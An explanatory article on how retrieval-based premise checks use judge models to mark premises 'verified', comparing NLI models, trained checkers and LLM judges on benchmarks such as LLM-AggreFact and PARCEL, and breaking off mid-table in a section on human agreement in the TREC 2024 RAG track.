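# Judge models in retrieval-based premise checks and what "verified" can mean

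## How a premise comes to be marked "verified"

A retrieval-based premise check automatically tests an argument against written sources. A program splits the argument into premises and searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to each one. A model of any type, called the judge, then decides whether the passages it receives, called the evidence packet, support the premise. If the judge decides that they do, the program marks the premise "verified".

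The method comes from automated fact-checking, which applies the same steps to single claims from news, science or the output of language models. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of fine-tuning language models, follows a version that Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023, which splits a text into claims, retrieves five Wikipedia passages for each, and has a language model classify the claim. When the claims are premises in an argument, a mistake about one also affects any conclusion that depends on it.

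### From argument to verdict

Take a constructed example. A resident wants the city council to lower the speed limit on residential streets from 50 to 30 km/h, and relies on five premises:

1. Most of the city's serious pedestrian crashes happen on residential streets.
2. A pedestrian hit at 50 km/h is more likely to die than one hit at 30 km/h.
3. In the neighbouring town, the lower limit reduced road deaths.
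4. The lower limit would add less than two minutes to an average car trip.
5. Two minutes of driving time is a price worth paying for fewer deaths.

Few people write arguments in that form. The resident more likely put premises 3 and 4 into one sentence and left premise 5 unstated, so the program that splits the text into premises, normally a language model, has to work out what the argument relies on and put it into words. Premise 5 is a value judgement, so crash statistics could not establish it.

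Mistakes in splitting a text into claims affect every later step. Zheng and Lee (2025), in *Reasoning-CV*, show OpenAI's GPT-4o splitting a sentence about Cristiano Ronaldo and his team losing all their international matches into parts that include the claim that Ronaldo has a team. That wasn't the point of the sentence, and almost any passage about him would support it. A part can also hide an assumption. Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025), in *If We May De-Presuppose*, give the example of a claim that a Bollywood film won the Oscar in 1928. A model may look for the film without first checking whether any Oscars were held that year, and none were. Premise 3 could go wrong in a worse way. If it were split again into "the neighbouring town lowered its limit" and "road deaths there fell", both parts would be easy to support, but the causal claim made by the word "reduced" would be lost.

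Search programs then rank passages by the words they share with the premise, by closeness of meaning, or by a mix of the two. Only the top few go into the packet, and passages left out play no part in the verdict. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) kept the five best sentences per claim. On the development set, these included at least one sentence of the annotated evidence for 94% of claims, but the program had already been given the document to search. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) caps the packet at eight passages and 16,000 characters.

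For premise 3, suppose the search returns two sentences from the neighbouring town's road report: "The 30 km/h limit took effect in March 2021. Nine people died on the town's roads in the two years before that date, and five in the two years after." The judge receives the premise and this text and returns a verdict.

The last step combines the verdicts. The usual rule is a logical "and", so the whole passes only if every part does. Zheng and Lee write this as $V \leftarrow v_1 \wedge v_2 \wedge \ldots \wedge v_p$. Where the judge returns probabilities, a program can take the lowest one, as *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does for comments in peer reviews. Under either rule, if the other four premises pass, whether the resident's argument passes depends on the verdict on premise 3.

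### "Fell after" and "reduced"

A strict reader will say that those two sentences don't support premise 3. The town's report gives a date and two counts, while the premise names a cause. Less traffic, new crossings or a faster ambulance service could have produced the same counts, and with numbers as small as nine and five, so could chance. *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) counts evidence as aligned with a causal claim only if the relation between the events is the same in both. Evidence that one event came after another therefore doesn't align with a claim that it happened because of the other. The guidelines of *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of wording that can bias news readers, give a similar example in which a new mayor takes office, crime rises 5% the next day, and the writer blames the mayor's policies.

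The lenient reading is also defensible, because officials who put a change of speed limit next to a count of deaths usually do so for a reason, and many readers will take the second sentence as describing the effect of the first. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, call this kind of inference "probabilistic enrichment", meaning that the reader adds something that is likely but that the text does not state. In one of their examples, a speaker remarks "It's absurd but I can't help it", and Sir James nods. Of 100 annotators who judged whether Sir James thinks it's absurd, 63 answered that this follows from the text, 35 that the text leaves it open, and 2 that the text contradicts it. Jiang and de Marneffe regard the first two answers as warranted.

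The strict reading is better for an argument about what speed limits do, because premise 3 contributes only the causal step. Still, a judge that returns "supported" here has not malfunctioned, since its verdict matches a standard that many careful people would apply. The mark "verified" does not show which standard that was.

How much support a judge requires can change the results a lot. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had fourteen language models answer clinical questions and back each claim with word-for-word quotes from medical guidelines. A judge then sorted the claims by whether the quotes supported every point, some points or none, or conflicted with the claim. With the same claims, quotes and judge, 97.7% of claims from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 pass if partial support is enough, and 37.1% pass if the quotes must cover every point. The stricter standard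 applies to any missing detail, and a missing cause is only one kind.

Some older evidence suggests how a model might judge premise 3. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024) trained Meta's Llama 2 models on statements about which of two events came first, then tested whether the models would infer that the first caused the second. They did so more often than chance, and the larger models did so more. But Llama 2 is long out of date, further training removed the tendency, and the task did not involve judging passages. The result is therefore little more than a reason to test a current judge on premises of this kind.

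### What the judge receives and what it returns

The oldest kind of judge still in common use is the natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier trained to decide whether one text entails another, contradicts it or leaves it open. Its terminology can mislead readers who come from argument analysis. In NLI, the "premise" is the passage and the "hypothesis" is the claim under test, so the resident's premise 3 is entered as a hypothesis.

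Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues gave their NLI model the claim with one retrieved sentence at a time. For each pair the model returned three probabilities, for entailment, neutral and contradiction. To get from five such sets to one verdict, they weighted each sentence $i$ by its relevance score $R_i$ and added up:

$$S_{\text{ent}} = \sum_i R_i\,p_i^{\text{ent}}, \qquad S_{\text{con}} = \sum_i R_i\,p_i^{\text{con}}, \qquad P_{\text{ent}} = \frac{S_{\text{ent}}}{S_{\text{ent}} + S_{\text{con}}}$$

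A claim counted as supported if $P_{\text{ent}}$ was at least 0.52, and as contradicted if $1 - P_{\text{ent}}$ was at least 0.52. The neutral probability was deliberately excluded so that four irrelevant sentences could not outweigh one relevant one.

The side effect is large. Suppose the model gives the sentence about road deaths 0.45 for entailment, 0.52 for neutral and 0.03 for contradiction. The most probable class is neutral, which would leave premise 3 open. But the formula, applied to that sentence alone, gives a $P_{\text{ent}}$ of 0.45/0.48, or 0.94, so premise 3 is marked as supported. Even a sentence with 0.97 for neutral, 0.02 for entailment and 0.01 for contradiction would pass, at 0.67. A verdict of "not enough evidence" requires a $P_{\text{ent}}$ in the narrow range between 0.48 and 0.52. The threshold is a poor guide for a premise whose evidence is merely suggestive, because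 it came from development claims that the source text always either supported or contradicted, so abstaining was always an error.

Small trained checkers only estimate whether a document supports a claim. MiniCheck, the best-known family, gives the probability of support as a number between 0 and 1. The pipeline in *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (2026) runs MiniCheck on each small fact within a claim and sorts the scores into supported, refuted and uncertain. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, use a single threshold of 0.5. If a checker gave premise 3 a score of 0.55, the premise would pass at that threshold but fail at 0.6, with no change in the evidence. Some checkers can only read a long document in chunks, and they pass a claim if any one chunk supports it. A claim that needs a sentence from the first page and another from the last can fail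 even though the document as a whole supports it.

An LLM judge is a general large language model that receives written instructions, the claim and the packet, and returns text, usually a verdict in a fixed format and often some reasoning. The wording of the instructions sets the standard of proof. Under the prompt that Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues wrote, the verdict is "Support" if the evidence clearly supports the claim, and the model has to interpret "clearly". *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, a second study by the Ostrava group (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), uses a much stricter prompt. The cited passages have to establish the whole claim, and partial evidence counts as not enough information. A judge that followed those instructions would not mark premise 3 "supported", because the town's report covers the fall in deaths but not the cause. Under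 the looser prompt, the judge could mark it either way.

Prompt wording can affect results even when nobody means to change the standard. Roy Dipta and Ferraro tried three prompts for the same verification task, and accuracy varied by up to six percentage points. Training also sets part of the standard, and users can't adjust that part. Zheng and Lee describe a partly trained model that rejected a claim because the claim had "many" where the evidence had "some", a paraphrase that a human judge might accept.

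Decision models, the newest kind, take a text and a statement and return the probability that the statement holds, without writing anything. The statement serves as the prompt. Song and colleagues sometimes ask whether a proposition is true according to the text, and sometimes whether the text contradicts it. Premise 3 might well fail the first question but would pass the second, because nothing in the town's report denies that the limit saved lives.

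### Supported, true, refuted

A passage supports a premise when the passage, taken at face value, establishes everything in the premise. A supported premise can still be false. If the town's clerk miscounted, the claim that deaths fell from nine to five is false even though the report fully supports it. Premise 2 could also be true and still be marked unsupported because the search found only passages about cyclists.

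The Ostrava group's system issues a "certificate", which contains a verdict and the findings and quotations behind it. Pavlíček and colleagues write that a certificate "is not a proof that the verdict is true". Their program checks that every quotation occurs word for word in the passage it cites. This check stops invented quotations, but it cannot determine what a genuine quotation establishes. A system could copy the sentence about nine and five deaths perfectly and still have no evidence about the cause.

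"Not supported" is also a weaker verdict than "refuted". To refute premise 3, a passage would have to contradict it, for example by reporting that the limit had no effect on deaths. The road report does not address this. A judge with a third label, "not enough information", can abstain here, but not every system has such a label. *Stick to What You Know* describes two verifiers, one with the labels "supported" and "not supported", the other with "true", "false" and "not known".

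Researchers often merge the labels for scoring. Zheng and Lee count "not enough information" as "refute" when a test allows only two answers. Roy Dipta and Ferraro count "partially supported" as "refuted" on WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia. Merging labels is harmless in a benchmark table if the reader knows about it, but in a report on the resident's argument it would turn "the sources found do not settle this" into "this is false".

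### Why the judge has the last word

The final step could use a logic solver, a program that determines whether a conclusion stated in a formal language must be true if the premises are. Someone could translate the resident's five premises into such a language, add a rule linking them to what the council should do, and have the solver confirm that the conclusion follows. A separate proof checker could then check each step of the derivation. Together, these checks guarantee only that the conclusion follows from the premises as formalized. They don't establish whether the lower limit reduced deaths in the neighbouring town, and the solver would certify the same argument if premise 3 were false. They also don't show that the formal version means what the resident meant.

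So the evidence that a premise holds comes from the judge's prediction. The judge is a trained model, and its predictions have an error rate.

Some systems add rules after the judge. In the pipeline of Pavlíček and colleagues that separates retrieval from judgement, the program accepts a "supported" verdict only if the judge also rated at least one passage as supporting, with a confidence of 0.6 or more, and reported that the evidence covers the claim. Otherwise the program changes the verdict to "not enough information". These rules check the judge's own reply, which limits the errors they can correct. In one case, the claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity, and retrieval had found a sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions. The judge's written reasoning correctly concluded that the claim was refuted, but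 its verdict field contained "supported". Because of this mismatch, the rules changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong. If the judge had misread the sentence consistently, with matching ratings throughout, the error would have passed both rules.

A typical report on the resident's argument would show the reader premise 3, the two sentences from the town and a mark. It would seldom include the prompt or the threshold, let alone how often the judge errs on premises of that kind. The reader can still reread the passage and judge it for themselves, but the mark makes that feel unnecessary.

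### Counting the errors

Researchers evaluate a judge by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which are answers given by people, sometimes after an adjudicator has settled disagreements. The counts below are invented, for a judge tested on 200 premises. The second row includes abstentions.

| | Reference: supported | Reference: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: "supported" | 135 | 20 (false support) | 155 |
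| Judge: any other verdict | 15 (missed support) | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

False support marks a premise "verified" when it should not be, and missed support leaves it unmarked when it should be "verified". The cell premise 3 falls in depends on the annotators as much as on the judge. If the annotators were strict and the judge was lenient, the judge's "supported" counts as one of the 20 cases of false support. If the annotators were lenient and the judge was strict, the judge's refusal counts as one of the 15 cases of missed support.

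The judge labels 165 of 200 premises correctly, or 82.5%. This overstates how well it performs, because 150 of the premises are supported and a program that always answered "supported" would score 75%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on supported premises with the accuracy on unsupported ones. The judge labels 135 of the 150 supported premises correctly (90%) and 30 of the 50 unsupported ones (60%), so its balanced accuracy is 75%, compared with 50% for the program that always answers "supported".

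Balanced accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes more often. A judge with the two shares reversed, 60% and 90%, would also score 75%, but it would mark far fewer unsupported premises "verified". Godbole and Jia found two leading judges that differed in roughly this way on one dataset. They also found that the best threshold depends on its purpose. When they tuned a judge's threshold for balanced accuracy on one set of news summaries, its estimate of how often a system produced unsupported claims was off by 14.8 percentage points on average. When they tuned the threshold for that estimate instead, the error was 1.9 points. Neither balanced accuracy nor the error in that estimate gives the probability that a "verified" premise is supported, which also depends on what share of the premises going in were supported.

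Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators. Suppose the rows of the table came from a second person instead of a judge. The two would agree on 82.5% of premises, but both choose "supported" about three times in four, so they would often agree by luck. The expected share of lucky agreement is $\frac{155}{200}\cdot\frac{150}{200} + \frac{45}{200}\cdot\frac{50}{200}$, about 0.64. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be:

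$$\kappa = \frac{0.825 - 0.6375}{1 - 0.6375} \approx 0.52$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level, so these two people's agreement is about halfway between. If the people who produced the reference labels agree no better than that, some of the judge's apparent errors in the table reflect disagreement among those people.

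## How judges score on labelled benchmarks

The main public benchmark for judges is LLM-AggreFact. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, assembled it from ten existing datasets, and RAGTruth later became the eleventh. Each item has a document, a claim and a human label, and the judge must decide whether the document supports the claim. The documents include news articles, meeting transcripts, Wikipedia passages and web pages. Language models wrote nearly all the claims, usually as part of a summary or an answer to a question. Only WiCE, the Wikipedia claims mentioned above, has human-written ones. Tang and colleagues left out datasets whose creators had planted errors in the claims, so models made the errors on their own.

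A judge's score on LLM-AggreFact is its balanced accuracy on each dataset, averaged over the datasets with equal weight. RAGTruth supplies 16,371 of the 29,320 test claims and WiCE only 358, yet each counts for one eleventh of the score. The benchmark has only two labels because Tang and colleagues merged contradicted claims, which were rare, with claims that the document neither supports nor contradicts. Most "unsupported" claims therefore go beyond the document rather than contradict it.

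### Scores from 2024 to 2026

NLI models scored poorly. T5-NLI-Mixed, which has 11 billion parameters, averaged 61.0%, where guessing gives 50%, while OpenAI's GPT-4 averaged 75.3%. Tang and colleagues attribute the weakness to training data, since standard NLI datasets contain few cases in which a claim makes several points and the evidence for each is spread over several sentences.

They had GPT-4 write such cases. In one method, a model splits a claim into single facts, and GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that establish it only when read together. GPT-4 then works all the sentences into a document. Leaving out one sentence gives a second document, on the same topic and in similar words, that no longer supports the claim. For the claim that road deaths fell in the resident's neighbouring town, the two sentences could give the count of deaths before the new limit, nine, and after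 it, five. Without the second count, the document would still be about road deaths in the town but would not show a fall. The other method starts from real documents and deletes their sentences one at a time.

The two methods produced about 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from an NLI dataset and trained MiniCheck-FT5, a model with 770 million parameters, on the combined set. It averaged 74.7%, almost matching GPT-4, at less than 1/400 of the cost.

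Scores have risen slowly since then. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) compared judges available in 2025, and *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) recorded the top of the public leaderboard on 15 November 2026.

| Judge | Type | Average balanced accuracy | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-NLI-Mixed | NLI model | 61.0% | 10 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | small trained checker | 74.7% | 10 |
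| GPT-4 | LLM judge | 75.3% | 10 |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 75.9% | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | LLM judge | 77.2% | 11 |
| MiniCheck-7B | small trained checker | 77.4% | 11 |
| Qwen3-32B | LLM judge | 77.6% | 11 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | decision model | 78.7% | 11 |
| nimble-v4-max | decision model | 79.5% | 11 |
| GauntletScore | three judges combined | 79.5% | 11 |

Decision models had the six highest published averages in November 2026. Hobbs and Hinson, who sell GauntletScore, combine two such models with a general LLM. Their system's 95% interval runs from 78.5% to 80.5%, so it is level with nimble-v4-max.

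On the ten original datasets alone, nimble-v4-max averages 78.4%, about three points higher than GPT-4 scored two and a half years earlier. The score rose from 80.4% to 87.1% on WiCE, but only from 59.2% to 60.4% on ExpertQA, which consists of answers to questions written by experts. Mistakes in the labels account for some of the remaining errors.

The current general models do not clearly beat the specialised ones. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) reports an average of 73.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 LLM-AggreFact claims. That probably understates the model's level, because Jev scored 73.3% on the same claims, more than five points below Jev's leaderboard average. Higher reasoning effort raised GPT-6 Astra's score only to 74.1%. But the prompt told it to answer without showing any reasoning, and even at high effort it typically used only about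 20 tokens for thinking, so the effect of longer reasoning remains unknown. The unnamed general LLM in Hobbs and Hinson's system scored 79.6% on a sample of 2,992 test claims. On FRANK, a separate set of news summaries, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, measured 76.5% for GPT-5 and 77.2% for a small checker they had trained.

### Equal averages, different errors

In January 2025, Godbole and Jia looked beyond such averages, examining five judges of the time on LLM-AggreFact's development data. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had the highest average, 77.4%, followed by GPT-4 Turbo at 76.2%. They then split RAGTruth into its four original parts, for a total of 14 datasets. This change alone put GPT-4 Turbo ahead, 76.9% to 76.7%.

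For each dataset, the overlap between the two judges is the number of claims both flagged as unsupported divided by the number at least one flagged. If each judge flags 30 claims and they have 20 in common, the overlap is 20 out of 40, or 50%. The actual overlap was below 50% on 5 of the 14 datasets and below 65% on 9. It was lower where unsupported claims were rare. Someone who used one of these judges to find the weak premises in an argument might have got a very different list with the other.

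ExpertQA is the clearest case of judges with similar balanced accuracy but different error rates. The balanced accuracies of GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B were within a point of each other, but GPT-4 Turbo passed 68% of the supported claims and 47% of the unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B passed 53% and 33%.

Averaged over the 14 datasets, both judges accepted unsupported claims (34% and 31%) more often than they rejected supported ones (12% and 16%). On AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, each judge accepted about 70% of the unsupported claims.

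Newer judges show the same kind of difference. Do Rosario and Atef found no reliable difference in average between Jev and GPT-6 Astra, but their counts give quite different error rates:

| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Average balanced accuracy | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| False support, share of 198 unsupported claims | 23.2% | 14.1% |
| Missed support, share of 297 supported claims | 18.2% | 26.6% |

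The 95% confidence interval for the gap in false support is 4.6 to 13.6 points. GPT-6 Astra is the better choice for a premise check meant mainly to avoid wrong "verified" marks, although Jev has higher plain accuracy (79.8% against 78.4%). At least one of the two judges flagged 265 claims, and both flagged 190 of these, an overlap of 72%. That is higher than most of the overlaps in Godbole and Jia's study, though it pools all the datasets rather than treating each separately.

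Hobbs and Hinson found a similar contrast. On their sample, two commercial decision models passed about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones, while the general LLM scored about 80% on both. Each model's average of the two rates is within two points of the others', but the decision models wrongly passed about a third of unsupported claims and the LLM about a fifth. GPT-4 Turbo's rates on the development data were similar to the decision models', at 88% and 66%. The comparison is rough because the claims differ, but it suggests that some of the newest judges are about as permissive as a leading judge of 2024.

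A user can make a judge stricter by accepting only confident verdicts. Do Rosario and Atef kept only the verdicts to which Jev gave the highest probabilities. Among the unsupported claims Jev still decided, the share it wrongly marked as supported fell to 2.1%. But it decided only 35% of all claims, so a premise check with this rule would leave most premises undecided.

### Why a judge misjudges how often a system errs

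Researchers also use judges to estimate how often a language model writes unsupported claims. Suppose a share $u$ of a model's claims is unsupported. If the judge catches a share $c$ of those and wrongly rejects a share $m$ of the supported ones, it will flag

$$\hat{u} = u\,c + (1-u)\,m$$

of all claims. The estimate is right only if the unsupported claims that the judge lets through happen to equal in number the supported ones that it rejects. Balanced accuracy doesn't guarantee that.

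On TofuEval-MediaSum, a set of interview summaries, two judges with similar balanced accuracy give very different estimates of the share of unsupported claims. Human annotators marked about 19.5% of the claims as unsupported. GPT-4 Turbo caught 40.7% of these and wrongly rejected 3.7% of the supported claims, so the estimate from its rejections is about 11%. MiniCheck-RoBERTa, a small checker from 2024, caught 62.7% and wrongly rejected 25.1%, which gives an estimate of about 32%. Balanced accuracy was 68.5% for GPT-4 Turbo and 68.8% for MiniCheck-RoBERTa.

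The errors grow when verdicts are combined. Godbole and Jia counted a summary as supported only if every claim in it was supported, and a premise check applies the same rule to the resident's five premises. The share of one model's summaries that contained an unsupported claim was 49% by the human labels, 19% by GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts and 79% by MiniCheck-RoBERTa's.

Model rankings were less affected. Godbole and Jia tested whether each judge could tell which of two language models made more unsupported claims. GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of the pairs and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B misjudged 20%, either by missing a statistically significant difference or by reporting one that the human labels did not show. Neither judge ranked a significantly worse model above a better one.

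No later study in this group repeats the analysis of individual systems, but Hobbs and Hinson publish enough figures to apply the formula to a 2026 decision model. On TofuEval-MediaSum, 24% of claims are labelled unsupported, and the model flags 13%. On RAGTruth, only 8% are labelled unsupported, and the model also flags 13%. Based on these flags, the two collections would look equally reliable, although TofuEval-MediaSum has three times the rate of unsupported claims. Someone who knows the model's error rates on similar text can correct the estimate.

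### Copied words and divided documents

Godbole and Jia also found that judges tended to pass unsupported claims with high word overlap with the document and to reject supported claims with low overlap. Overlap here means the share of adjacent word pairs in a claim that also occur in the document. For summaries and long answers, the judges caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the highest overlap.

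In a constructed example based on the town's road report, the claim "Five people died on the town's roads in the two years before that date" shares 12 of its 13 word pairs with the report but is wrong, because the report gives nine deaths for those years. "Fewer people were killed in local traffic after March 2021" shares only one of its nine word pairs, but the report's counts support it. A judge with this bias would be more likely to pass the wrong claim and reject the right one. People who write arguments usually put their evidence in their own words, so the bias could lead a judge to reject some of their well-supported premises.

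The evidence that newer judges are biased towards copied wording is indirect. In AggreFact-CNN, each claim is a summary of several sentences, and the unsupported summaries that Hobbs and Hinson describe are mostly right except for one detail, such as a wrong time or two sides swapped. One of their decision models caught only 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries. Their combined system, which also checks the parts of a claim separately, caught 33. The combined system had more trouble with AggreFact-XSum, where one-sentence summaries paraphrase heavily, and passed only 65% of the supported claims. Both results fit such a bias, but Hobbs and Hinson did not sort claims by overlap, and they relied on AI agents to do the reading when they investigated the causes of errors.

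Checking the parts of a claim separately doesn't always help. Tang and colleagues split the benchmark's claims, most of them single sentences, into smaller facts. GPT-4's score rose by 0.3 points and MiniCheck-FT5's fell by 1.4, while the number of checks rose two- to fourfold. Splitting probably helps mainly when a claim is long enough that a judge could miss an error in it.

Godbole and Jia tested the effect of reading a document in chunks, as some small checkers must. They ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on complete documents and then on the same documents split into pieces of 500 tokens, or word fragments. Average balanced accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 75.9%. On WiCE, however, the share of supported claims whose support the model missed rose from 16% to 36%, while false support fell from 14% to 10%.

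The cause was claims that draw on distant parts of a document. Godbole and Jia identified claims for which no single piece contained all the word pairs that the claim shared with the document. On 8 of 11 datasets, cutting the document into pieces changed more than 10% of the verdicts on these claims to "unsupported". It rarely changed a verdict the other way. Verdicts changed less often when one piece contained all the shared word pairs.

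Most current LLM judges can read a long report without having it cut into pieces, but scores are still lower on longer documents. One of Hobbs and Hinson's decision models reached 80.2% on documents under 200 words and 74.7% on those of 800 or more, although the two groups contain different mixes of datasets. Retrieval can also separate pieces of evidence that belong together. If the search program selects the sentence about nine deaths but leaves out the one that gives the date of the new limit, the judge will have too little evidence, however much it can read.

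### Whole court opinions

Judges appear much more reliable on a recent legal benchmark. Lawyers often follow a citation with a short note in parentheses on what the court decided. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tests whether models can tell if the cited decision supports such a note. Their benchmark, PARCEL, uses 85 decisions from New York State's Court of Appeals. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, they generated 849 notes that the decisions support and then altered these notes to make unsupported ones.

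About 1,700 of the altered notes contradict the decision by naming the wrong person or statute, reversing the outcome, or attributing the majority's ruling to a dissenting judge. About 850 others contain something absent from the decision, such as an invented precedent or a plausible date for a motion. Each model received the whole opinion and one note, and labelled the note "supported", "refuted" or "not found".

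Six of the seven models exceeded 90% accuracy, and Gemini 3 Flash reached 97%. Only Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model from Meta, fell short, at 81%. The rates of false support show a difference that accuracy hides:

| Model | Accuracy | False support, contradicted claims | False support, absent claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 3.37% | 3.67% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95% | 2.41% | 8.25% |
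| GLM-4.7 | 94% | 1.18% | 9.55% |
| Qwen3 235B | 93% | 2.95% | 12.60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 9.14% | 11.66% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 90% | 6.73% | 13.43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 4.42% | 48.76% |

GLM-4.7 accepted about 1.2% of contradicted claims and nearly 10% of absent ones. Llama 3.3 widens the average gap between the two rates, but without it the averages are still 4.3% for contradicted claims and 9.9% for absent ones. Gemini 3 Flash is the exception, with almost equal rates. Demir and Canbaz used that model to create the claims, so its result may not apply to claims from other sources.

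Absence of support is harder to detect than contradiction, partly for logical reasons. A single sentence can contradict a claim, but to establish that a document does not support the claim, a judge has to consider every sentence and rule out that several together imply it. The invented details in PARCEL are plausible and use the vocabulary of the case, so nothing in the opinion conflicts with them. A judge that mainly looks for a conflict will find none and may treat that as support.

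Knowledge from training adds to the problem. One note described an appeal from a conviction for leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was injured. The decision gave only the number of the section of traffic law that makes this a crime. Most models answered "supported", because the description is legally correct, but Demir and Canbaz count it as "not found", because the decision never says what the section covers. A lawyer might reasonably object to that label, but relying on training could cause a clearer error with premise 3. A judge trained on many studies in which lower speed limits reduced deaths might pass the claim about the neighbouring town even if the packet contained only the date of the new limit.

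Judges differ in whether they find details absent from the source the hardest errors to identify. Bai and colleagues gave models 519 summaries, some accurate and some with a planted error of a known type, and asked them to name the type of any error. GPT-4o identified 84% of the added details and 80% of the errors in which a wrong verb or relation changed what happened. GPT-4.1 identified 63% and 86%, respectively. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few examples of each type.

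Bai and colleagues also tested relations between events, the kind of relation at issue in premise 3. When they reversed a link such as cause and effect, GPT-5 named the error type in 17% of cases, GPT-4o in 3% and OpenAI's o3 in none. The models seldom recognised what was wrong, but these figures don't show how often they would have accepted the sentences as supported, because rejecting a sentence for another reason also counted as wrong.

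Llama 3.3 70B averages 74.5% on LLM-AggreFact in Bergeron and colleagues' table, while its results on PARCEL, the legal benchmark, give a balanced accuracy of about 85% when reduced to supported and unsupported. Because the model is the same, the legal benchmark must be easier in some respect, and its higher scores shouldn't be read as progress since LLM-AggreFact. One likely reason is that a planted error changes a definite point, while an error in a naturally written summary can be a matter of degree. PARCEL's labels also follow from how the claims were made, so they don't depend on annotators agreeing.

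A judge's score also depends on the mix of claims. Two thirds of PARCEL's unsupported claims contradict the decision, whereas contradictions are rare in LLM-AggreFact. GLM-4.7's overall rate of false support in PARCEL is 4.0%, but it would be 9.6% if every unsupported claim were absent from the decision rather than contradicted by it. Premise checks probably involve many more absent claims than contradicted ones, because searching for evidence on a weak premise tends to return passages that are merely related to it.

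### Applying a score to a new domain

A single judge's scores vary widely across the eleven datasets, none of which consists of premises taken from arguments. Nimble-v4-max averages 79.5% overall, but gets 90.5% on RAGTruth and 60.4% on ExpertQA. We can't tell from the average which of these two scores would be closer to its score on council reports about road safety.

Differences between judges also vary by dataset and often cancel out. In Do Rosario and Atef's sample, GPT-6 Astra beat Jev by 20 points on AggreFact-CNN and lost by 14 on ExpertQA. These figures rest on 45 claims per dataset, with only seven or eight unsupported, so a few verdicts could change them considerably. Even so, the two judges nearly tie on the overall average because gains on some kinds of text offset losses on others, and a user with only one kind of text might see a large difference.

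A judge's accuracy also depends on the kind of reasoning a claim requires. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared seventeen judges on several tasks in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. Jev came within about two points of GPT-6 Astra when judging whether supplied evidence supports an answer, but fell behind by 7 to 28 points on judgements that required expert knowledge, mathematics, code or logic. Premise 4 of the resident's argument could require either kind of judgement. If a report states that the lower limit adds 90 seconds to an average trip, the judge only has to read it. If the report instead gives distances and speeds, the judge has to calculate the added time, and its score on claims stated directly in the evidence is a poor guide to how often it will do so correctly.

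The five best published averages in November 2026 lay within one point of each other, and Hobbs and Hinson's 95% interval was two points wide, so small differences in rank mean little. They mean even less in a new domain, because the test labels have been public for years and a judge may have seen some of them in training, which would raise its score on the benchmark but not on new premises.

Godbole and Jia advise users to have people label a sample from their own domain and to compare the judge's verdicts with those labels. They recommend including claims that paraphrase heavily and claims that draw on distant parts of a document. The number of unsupported claims matters more than the sample's size. Only 57 of the 558 test claims in AggreFact-CNN are unsupported, and Hobbs and Hinson report a 95% interval of 69.8% to 83.0% for their system on it.

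## How far people agree on whether a passage supports a sentence

Some of a judge's apparent errors on a benchmark may only reflect disagreement between people. Researchers measure how far people agree by having several people, or people and a model, label the same sentences against the same sources.

### GPT-4o and the TREC assessors

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises every year, compares search systems on shared tasks. In 2024, one task was to write an answer from a collection of web pages and cite passages for each sentence. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compares how NIST's trained assessors and GPT-4o judged the citations of 45 systems on 36 topics. The topics, such as how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships, came from Bing's search logs and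 called for long answers.

Each judgment concerned one sentence and the first passage it cited, which was usually 500 to 1,000 characters long. "Full support" meant that the passage supported everything in the sentence, "partial support" that it supported only some parts, and "no support" that it supported none. GPT-4o labeled the same pairs using much the same definitions, without giving any reasoning.

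The assessors made 10,907 judgments. They made 6,742 of them, on 22 topics, without first seeing GPT-4o's label. For the other 4,165, on 14 topics, they saw the label first and could keep it or change it.

When the assessors worked from scratch, they and GPT-4o chose the same label 56% of the time. The table shows each combination of labels as a share of the 6,742 judgments. Some cells were calculated from the published totals.

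| | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor: full | 30.4% | 8.9% | 1.5% | 40.8% |
| Assessor: partial | 9.8% | 11.9% | 2.8% | 24.5% |
| Assessor: none | 5.9% | 15.1% | 13.7% | 34.7% |
| Total | 46.1% | 35.9% | 18.0% | 100% |

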